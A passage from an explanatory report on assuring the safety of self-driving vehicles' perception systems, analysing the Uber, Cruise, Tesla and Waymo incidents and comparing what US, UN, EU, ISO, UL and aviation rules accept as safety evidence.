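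| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | unknown object (from lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown object | switches between stationary and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
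| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

When an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its sensors detected her, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its class and its previous positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the class changed. As a result, it treated her as stationary after most changes. When a class lasted for more than a moment, the software assumed that she was moving along the next lane like other traffic, so in neither case did it predict that she would cross the car's path.

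Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 m from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the collision. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², building up by at most 5 m/s² each second, and within those limits the car needed about 42 m to stop. It could still have stopped if the software had recognised then that the pedestrian was crossing. The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when only about 22 m remained. Even if braking had reached 7 m/s² instantly, the car would have needed 27 m to stop.

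The software then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this pause to keep false alarms from causing needless hard braking. It relied on the operator to intervene, but the software did not alert her when the pause began. After the pause, Uber's design allowed hard braking only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it could not, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

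The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, which might have served as an independent monitor. The misclassification was therefore one of several faults, along with the path prediction, the pause, the operator's inattention and the missing backup.

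The detector would have passed the 17-frame rule, because it registered an object 5.6 seconds before impact, or 56 frames at ten frames a second. Checking the ODD would not have helped either, because Uber allowed testing at night, on dry city roads, at up to 45 mph.

Staged trials with a person pushing a bicycle across a road in the middle of a block could have exposed the fault in Uber's software. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's final report, however, the software assigned such pedestrians no destination but could predict a crossing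 if it classified them as pedestrians for long enough.

Engineers could also have found this fault by formal analysis, without any model of the camera, because the rule that discards an object's history is ordinary program logic. They could have let the object's class change arbitrarily at every step, as Păsăreanu and colleagues let the taxiing network's estimates be arbitrarily wrong, and searched for a collision. They would have found one quickly, because an object that changes class often enough never appears to move until it is in the car's lane.

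### Cruise, 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on, dragging her 20 feet (about 6 m) underneath it. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to investigate. According to Koopman (2024), the published report has 109 pages largely about who knew what and when, and 86 pages of technical analysis with redactions.

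IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports Exponent's finding that the Cruise taxi accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian until another car hit her. According to Fox Business, the taxi's sensors also registered that collision, but the taxi slowed only slightly before hitting her itself. Smart Cities Dive gives its speed at impact as 18.6 mph.

The worse errors came afterwards, and Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three from Exponent's analysis. The software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the taxi had hit her, and where the taxi was. Because of these errors, the taxi drove on instead of making an emergency stop. The planning software may have worked as designed on false information, but the redactions make this hard to check. Press accounts of the investigation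 also deserve some caution, because Luu read five before skimming the report itself and suspected that the writers of four had not read it.

The case also shows that a fallback is unsafe if it moves a car with a person underneath. The usual requirement to keep a minimum distance from every object doesn't help here, because the car has already violated it. An assessor should therefore ask for a separate requirement for the period after a collision. For example, the car might have to stay where it is after any contact with a person until a human has checked the scene. Staged collisions with dummies, including some struck first by another vehicle, would test whether it does.

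### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while a driver watches the road and stays responsible. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA began investigating this software in October 2024 and upgraded the case in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, the second stage of a defect investigation. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles.

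NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The defect is still an allegation, but if NHTSA's account is right, the cameras missed the vehicle and the monitor failed to detect that the cameras were having difficulty. Both depend on the same images, so glare can cause both to fail. A driver can step in only with enough warning, which makes it hard to count these crashes simply as failures of human supervision.

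Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash occurred. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

NHTSA next asked Tesla for the kind of missing evidence an assessor would request. In a July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asked for the monitor's true and false alarms, its missed detections, and its alarm threshold. It also requested the number of training and test examples with fog, glare and dust, and the time between the first sign of trouble and the driver's alert. Other questions covered an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" and a 2024 change that turned one alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla had until 12 August to reply.

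The letter also quotes Tesla's public statements about where FSD works, including one in which Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". Supporting that claim would require test evidence from fog and low sun.

### Two Waymo recalls that concern roads

In most recalls of driverless cars, the company changes software or operating rules rather than parts. Waymo's recall of May 2026 followed a single event on 20 April, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, then drove on at reduced speed. The car's perception therefore worked, but its decision to continue was wrong.

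The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with software going back to March 2022, so the fault may have been in the fleet for up to four years before this event. A staged test or a simulation with a flooded lane could have exposed it. As a first remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD the same day with weather rules and map changes that keep cars away from faster roads at risk of flooding. This protects passengers quickly, but the safety argument now depends on forecasts and maps instead of what the car does when it sees water. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed.

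A month later, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles. Its cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites on several occasions, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). That behaviour alone does not show which part of the system failed. The network might have missed the cones, the software might have relied on a map that showed the ramp as open, or the planner might have treated a gap between the barriers as a permitted route. Each explanation calls for different evidence, so an assessor would need the logs from the individual cases.

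### School buses that Waymo's cars passed

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car failed to remain stopped for such a bus, and in December Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo blames an interaction between two parts of its software. One keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. The other predicts what other road users intend to do, and Waymo changed it in a release dated 20 August 2025. After the change, the software sometimes concluded that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. By this account, the cars detected the bus correctly and the error lay in prediction and planning. Waymo knew of 12 police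 citations and no collisions, and it installed a fix in all the cars between 5 and 17 November.

Other records fit this explanation only partly. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reports six cases there since May, and the August release cannot explain any that came before it. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the Austin school district had counted 20 cases by 5 December, the last of them after the fix. Education Week (2026) put the count at 23 in January.

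A case on 12 January 2026 shows a different fault. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Its software sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

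The remote agent's answer was wrong, but it is unclear whether perception also failed. The question suggests that the software was unsure about the signals, and Waymo told FOX 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*) that it had collected data on bus light patterns with the school district. Such data would help a detector but do little to fix the planning fault described in the recall. However, the NTSB's account is preliminary and does not give the detector's output, so the public record does not show how many of the cases began with a perception error.

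In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency opened it because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy (Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026). Waymo says that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

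### Testing again after every software change

The feature that avoids blocking buses was in the software before August 2025 and, by Waymo's account, had not caused this behaviour. It became dangerous when another part of the software began giving it new predictions. Retesting only that part would not have been enough, since the new predictions may well have been better on average. The team needed to test the whole car in situations where the old feature used the new predictions.

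A written contract between the two parts would make this easier. If it had required the predictor never to report that a school bus with its stop arm out is about to leave, engineers could have replayed recorded bus stops through the new predictor before release and counted the violations.

A fix is also a software change, and a short period without citations afterwards is weak evidence that it worked. The 12 citations fell within 51 days, or about one every four days. If that was the true rate, about 13 days without a citation would support, with 95% confidence, only the claim that the rate had fallen at all. To show that it had fallen to a tenth, the team would have needed about 128 days without a citation, from 17 November until late March. A single citation in that time would have raised the requirement to about 200 days.

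The same calculation gives some support to Waymo's recent claim. The start of April to 9 November is 222 days, or about 140 after subtracting an assumed 80-day summer break. No citations in 140 days would mean, with 95% confidence, that the citation rate was below about a tenth of its autumn 2025 level. This assumes that the cars met buses as often as before and that cameras caught violations as reliably. Even if the rate did fall, later changes may have caused the improvement, rather than the November 2025 fix.

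Staged tests give an answer sooner. Running 3,000 staged bus stops on one track, at five minutes each, takes a little over ten days of testing day and night. If the cars pass every test, the team can claim that the cars fail at fewer than 1 in 1,000 such stops. Waymo began installing its fix six days after deciding on it. It says validation was successful, but the filing gives no details of the tests. A useful set of tests would include buses with different lights and cars in different lanes. It would also include the remote staff, because a trial without the staff could not have exposed the error of 12 January.

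The assessor can also use the release history to judge how likely a new version is to be no worse than the last, which the conservative Bayesian method requires as an input. If one in 20 earlier releases introduced a dangerous fault, the assessor can hardly claim to be 99% sure that the next one will be no worse.

### Which evidence could have exposed each fault

The table lists the links that failed according to the public accounts, and tests or analyses that could have revealed the fault beforehand.

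| Case | Failed link | Evidence that could have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | classification, path prediction, delayed braking, operator | staged crossings with a bicycle; a search that lets the class change at every step |
| Cruise, San Francisco | estimated positions after the collision | staged collisions with dummies; a check of the next manoeuvre under wrong estimates |
| Tesla, poor visibility | camera perception and its monitor, as alleged | the monitor's miss rate and warning time on drives through fog, glare and dust |
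| Waymo, buses in autumn 2025 | prediction and planning, by Waymo's account | recorded bus stops replayed through each new release |
| Waymo, bus on 12 January 2026 | remote assistance, possibly also perception | staged bus stops that include the remote staff |
| Waymo, flooded road | planning | staged or simulated floods on faster roads |
| Waymo, construction zones | perception, map or planning | staged ramp closures that are not on the map |

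Certificates against small pixel changes would have been of little use in these cases, because none is known to have begun with a slight change to an image. Formal methods would have been most useful for checking the logic that acts on perception's output, such as the Uber code that discarded tracking histories, but they could not have shown that a camera system would detect a lorry through glare.

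The last column benefits from hindsight. A tester in 2017 had no particular reason to pick a person, a bicycle and a road without a crosswalk from among thousands of combinations, and a test plan that covers every pair of conditions could still have missed all three together. This objection applies less to the arbitrary search, which doesn't require anyone to think of including a bicycle.

### What a handful of cases can support

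A single case can refute a general assumption. The Tempe crash showed that a vehicle can detect an object in time and still hit it, and the January school bus case showed that remote staff do not always correctly resolve the software's uncertainty. A case can also count heavily against a claimed failure rate. If a company claims one failure in a billion hours and a failure occurs within the first million, either the claim is wrong or an event with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 has happened.

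One case does not give a usable rate, however. With 95% confidence, a single observed event is compatible with an expected number from about 0.03 to 5.6, a 200-fold range. Nine events narrow the range to between 4.1 and 17, but Tesla's nine crashes still don't give a rate because nobody outside the company knows how far FSD has driven in fog, dust or glare. If it was a million miles, the rate would be nine crashes per million miles. If it was 100 million, the rate would be 0.09 per million. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage with FSD engaged, but not for a breakdown by visibility.

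The cases are also a selected sample. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, a school police chief says that the bus drivers had reported nothing and that his department found the violations on video from stop-arm cameras. A city without such cameras might have just as many violations and no record of them. Tesla told NHTSA that its data and labels had gaps, which the agency believes may have led to under-reporting. Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026) reports further deaths from federal records, but redactions in those records limit what the public can learn.

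Crash records omit almost all near misses. If attentive operators had caught 99 of every 100 errors like the one in Tempe, one death would represent about 100 errors, and the other 99 would not be in any crash database. The proportion of cases attributed to perception is also unreliable. The software's log includes wrong classifications and bad plans, but a cyclist it never detects is missing from its list of objects, so investigators have to notice him on video. Counts based on logs alone would therefore understate missed detections.

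A single failure should prompt a search for others like it. When NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation, it knew of one incident. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency concluded that other incidents had probably already happened (NHTSA, 2025), and records from Austin and Atlanta soon showed that they had. An assessor who learns of one failure can ask the developer to search its recordings for every similar encounter, including those that ended well. Dividing the number of failures by the number of encounters then gives a failure rate.

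## What regulators and standards accept as evidence

NHTSA opened its investigations of Tesla and Waymo when the cars were already on public roads. In the European Union and Japan, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, so the company must present its evidence earlier. Aviation authorities also want evidence before an aircraft enters service, and they set the strictest numerical targets. None of the rules and standards described here requires a proof that a perception network is correct, and the evidence they do require varies widely.

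### Self-certification in the United States

Car makers in the United States certify their own vehicles against binding federal standards, which by law must be specific and objective, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that no federal safety rule for automated driving is in force. Federal law therefore allows a company to put a perception network on the road without showing NHTSA any tests of it, although states can add their own conditions.

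NHTSA gets most of its evidence after vehicles are on the road. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving, and it can seek a recall if it finds a defect. Its *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examines how 81 existing standards apply to automated vehicles and other new designs and how to show that these vehicles meet them, so it doesn't add a test of perception.

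NHTSA sets pass/fail tests for one function that relies on perception. Its 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, as issued, requires new cars from September 2029 to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, and to detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. The tests measure what the car does on a track, whether or not it uses a neural network. They apply to cars with a human driver and cover a few staged situations, so passing them is weak evidence of how a driverless car would perform at a busy junction.

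### The two UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, voted for the same set of rules for self-driving cars under two treaties. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in the first vote and agreed unanimously. Under this agreement, a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China don't belong to it. They were among 13 countries that added the rules to a 1998 agreement, which doesn't require countries to accept each other's approvals.

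The vote did not put the rules into force. According to the treaty notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), UN Regulation No. 185, as the 1958 version will be called, is still a draft. It takes effect after six months, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties object, which would take 13 objections. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier date, about a month away.

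The 1998 version, called a Global Technical Regulation, does not take effect on the same date in every country. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and gives written notice if it cannot. Sidley expects that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into federal rules.

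### What a company has to show under the UN rules

The rules apply to systems of Level 3 and above, which do all the driving within a stated ODD. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* notes that this driving includes real-time perception. A company must run an audited safety management system that sets responsibilities and procedures for the whole life of the product. It must test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and show that its simulators are credible. It must also write a safety case, monitor its cars after release, report serious events and fit each car with a recorder for safety data.

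In the draft that Sidley analysed, the requirement that most directly concerns perception is that the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events relevant to" its driving. Sidley found that the draft set no quantitative performance requirements and did not require a particular technology. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) shows that the later amendments mostly corrected wording and numbering, with some changes to fallback and data recording. The rules therefore don't give the city car's assessor a limit on how many frames its detector may miss. The company has to derive that figure itself, as in the 17-frame calculation, and defend it in the safety case.

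Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. A proof could be part of such a safety case, because the company chooses which arguments to include. But if the proof uses generated camera images, the assessor can reasonably ask for evidence that they are realistic, as for a simulator.

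Countries and industry groups are also drafting guidance, which explains the rules without adding obligations. Several proposals listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) concern how much testing is enough. The European Commission proposed judging test coverage by the operational environment, the driving skills tested, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic law, with none of these sufficient alone. Its revised text dropped references to statistical methods for choosing sample sizes in tests of the fallback response, and encourages manufacturers to show how they calculated the number of participants in trials with people. A company could therefore follow this guidance by presenting a set of scenarios with good coverage, without stating a failure rate.

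The experts also had trouble listing what a car must detect. In May 2026, a representative of Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". The draft already listed animal behaviours as specifically as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the question to a later meeting. An assessor who relies on the regulation's definition would still have to ask the company which animals its detector was trained to find.

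### The competent and careful driver

Under the UN rules, an automated car must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", but nobody has measured a failure rate for such a driver. The UK Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the safety principles for authorising self-driving vehicles, proposes the same standard. The department argues that this standard is higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. In its workshops, members of the public described careful driving in terms of behaviour and rarely used statistics.

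The department cites Waymo's figure of 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles as evidence that the standard is achievable, but warns that it comes from one operator. The comparison is also with average drivers rather than careful ones. If careful drivers have, say, half the average rate of fatal crashes, a company would need 550 million miles without a death to show that it matches them, instead of RAND's 275 million.

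A British proposal for the UN guidance would let the manufacturer choose its method and explain how it applies the standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). The manufacturer could, for instance, compare the car with a model of a reference driver or check a list of behaviours. The choice of driver model can change the result. Suppose an obstacle appears 30 m in front of the city car at 13.4 m/s, and the reference driver brakes at 6 m/s². A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds stops in 25 m, so the car must avoid the obstacle too. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds needs 35 m and hits it, so by this comparison the car may hit it as well.

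### Vehicle rules that set numbers

An earlier UN regulation, No. 157, sets a minimum detection distance for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. If the system's top speed is 60 km/h, its sensors must detect road users at least 46 m ahead, and a test house checks the distance that the manufacturer declares. With the city car's reaction time and brakes, a car at 60 km/h needs about 31.5 m to stop, which leaves eight frames to spare at ten frames a second. The requirement is easy to check because it names a distance, but it doesn't limit how often the detector may miss an object at that distance.

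The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It requires a safety management system, tests over set ranges of scenarios, credible simulation and data from vehicles in use. It also gives an indicative acceptance criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. At 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, less than half the US rate used by RAND. Showing it by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a hundred cars running day and night. The criterion is a starting point for setting test targets, and companies don't have to demonstrate it on the road before approval.

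Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China is drafting mandatory standards for Levels 3 and 4 that build on the UN's global regulation but have more detailed technical requirements. It is not yet clear whether these will include tests of perception.

### The ISO and UL standards

Companies use voluntary standards to fill gaps in the regulations. The older one for cars, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. For the most dangerous functions, it sets a target for random hardware failures, such as a camera chip burning out, of fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour. The target does not count cases where a working camera and network overlook a cyclist, because nothing has broken.

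ISO 21448 (2022) covers this second kind of hazard, which it calls the safety of the intended functionality. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the team knows about them. Before the Tempe crash, a person crossing away from a crosswalk was a hazardous situation that Uber didn't know about. The team searches for such situations, changes the system to make them safe, and argues that the risk from the remaining hazardous situations, known and unknown, is acceptable. The team chooses the acceptance criterion and works out how much testing is needed to show that the system meets it. The standard's examples use the same kind of statistics as the rule of three.

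ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard, adapts this approach to AI components in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements on the learned component, control of the data throughout its life, and an assurance argument that ties the evidence together. It sets no maximum miss rate for a detector. The related standard ISO 26262 recommends, but does not require, formal verification of ordinary software for functions whose failure would be most dangerous.

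UL 4600, which the US standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers the safety case for self-driving vehicles. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University led the drafting. The standard gives long lists of hazards and pitfalls so that teams don't overlook a topic, but it prescribes no test or pass mark. It also calls for indicators that show when a claim in the safety case has become false. If the claim is that the city car's detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 obstacles at 45 m, the company has to keep counting misses. A miss rate above that limit invalidates the claim even if there hasn't been a crash.

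### Aviation's billion flight hours

On large airliners, a failure condition that would probably destroy the aircraft may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause it. Testing alone cannot show such a low rate, as Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993, and counting images instead of flight hours does not help. Suppose a camera system guides the last 30 seconds of a one-hour flight and processes 300 images. If one bad estimate could cause a crash, the network could be wrong in only one image in 300 billion. A million independent test images without an error support a claim of about one error in 330,000 images, which is 900,000 times the allowed rate.

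Designers can relax the requirement on the network by adding equipment such as an independent monitor. If the monitor catches 999 of every 1,000 network failures, the network can be allowed to fail in one landing in a million. Showing that it meets this rate takes three million landings without a failure. The requirement can be relaxed this far only if the monitor doesn't tend to fail in the same conditions as the network.

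Aviation authorities assess ordinary software under DO-178C, a standard that sets the amount of checking by how bad a failure would be and does not require a failure probability. Engineers trace every requirement to the code and test it, and for the most critical software they also show that the tests exercise each decision in the code. A supplement, DO-333, lets them replace some of these tests with formal proofs. These proofs depend on a written requirement for each part of the code, which nobody can supply for a perception network.

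The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing a substitute for conventional software assurance, called learning assurance. In its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), EASA asks applicants to define the operational design domain (ODD), show that the data are complete and representative of it, and test how stable the trained model is. It also asks for a bound on how much worse the model could perform on new data than on its training data. Theoretical bounds for large networks are often so loose that they allow almost any error rate, so in practice applicants will depend on separate test data. The paper covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

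EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace studied formal methods in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), using a network that predicts how long a machine bearing will last from measurements such as vibration. Engineers can write requirements for such a network in terms of physical quantities, for example that small changes in the readings must not change the prediction much. The study is therefore encouraging for sensor data of this kind, but much less so for cameras. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed guidance on AI trustworthiness to accompany the aviation rules.

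Industry is writing its own process standard, called ARP6983 by SAE, the US engineering society, and ED-324 by EUROCAE, its European counterpart. It was still a draft when EASA opened its consultation, so applicants could not yet rely on it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* favours introducing AI gradually, starting where failures do least harm, and separates systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service. It contains no test or proof that would get a perception network approved.

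### Comparing the requirements

| Rules or standard | What a company shows for learned perception | Role of proof | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal vehicle rules | no evidence before sale for driverless cars; crash reports afterwards | none | speeds in the emergency-braking tests |
| UN Regulation No. 185 and the global regulation | safety case, audited management, three kinds of testing, monitoring | possible, not required | none for perception |
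| UN Regulation No. 157 | measured detection range | not required | 46 m at 60 km/h |
| EU approval rules of 2022 | scenario tests, safety management, data from use | not required | indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour |
| ISO 21448 | search for hazardous conditions, residual risk | possible, not required | chosen by the company |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | requirements on the network and its data, assurance argument | possible, not required | chosen by the company |
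| UL 4600 | safety case, indicators, independent assessment | possible, not required | chosen by the company |
| EASA concept paper | learning assurance | one possible method | none for the network; 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures |
| SAE and EUROCAE draft | a controlled development process | not final | not final |
| FAA roadmap | no AI-specific method yet | accepted for ordinary software | none for the network; 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures |

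Sidley concludes that regulators "are uniting on the question of how to prove an ADS is safe", by which it means they are adopting the safety case. The table supports this for the UN rules and the newer car standards, all of which combine a structured argument with several kinds of evidence. The conclusion doesn't hold for the United States, where driverless cars need no federal approval, or for the older UN rule on lane keeping. EASA also wants an argument, but within a system that keeps its billion-hour target. China and the European Union have joined the common approach and are adding their own details.

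Even supporters of the UN rules consider them unfinished. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls them the beginning of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the work listed for a second phase includes how to test whether a safety case is suitable and how to generate its evidence, the questions an assessor of perception most needs answered.

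There is also disagreement about how to treat a retrained network. A paper the Netherlands submitted in October 2026 describes a technology-neutral system that requires neither special AI tests for each product nor a new approval for each model update, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). This would make frequent improvements practical. But Waymo's school-bus fault appeared after a software release, and under such a system only the company would check a release like that before it reached the road.

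### When the developer chooses the evidence

The main objection to the safety case is that the company making the claim also selects the evidence for it. Nancy Leveson made this criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She wrote that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence against it, and that engineers should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe.

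A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case missed the danger, largely because the people who wrote it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

Selective reporting can also mislead without any false statement. Suppose the city car's detector misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, and each test campaign consists of 3,000 approaches. Each campaign then has a 5% chance of finding no misses. A company that runs 14 campaigns, adjusting the test set each time, has about an even chance of getting at least one with no misses. If it reports only that one, the safety case will contain a 95% confidence bound below 1 in 1,000 that looks sound.

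Someone independent usually checks the manufacturer's safety evidence. Under the UN rules, auditors examine the safety management system, and the authority can ask for demonstrations and more tests. In the proposed guidance, the authority's assessor picks scenarios for confirmatory tests, which may be inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. If the car has a collision during the manufacturer's road testing, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause and, if the car contributed, show before approval that it has dealt with the problem. UL 4600 also requires an independent assessment.

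These checks are good at exposing systematic faults, such as a detector that never reports a cable across the road, if the assessor thinks to test for them. They reveal little about rare failures. A detector that misses 1 obstacle in 100 has about a 60% chance of passing 50 confirmatory tests in a row. In a related criticism of the EU's rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) considers an audit insufficient to show that a car obeys another country's traffic laws, and wants tests on that country's roads.

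An auditor can also fail. Haddon-Cave criticised QinetiQ, the defence company that was independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, for endorsing work it had not properly checked.

Audits are more useful when the auditor controls the sample. If the company had to register each test campaign before running it, it could not leave out the 13 campaigns with misses without the auditor noticing. The auditor can also draw recorded drives at random from raw storage and look for each one in the company's report. If the company has left out 1% of its drives, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing drives.
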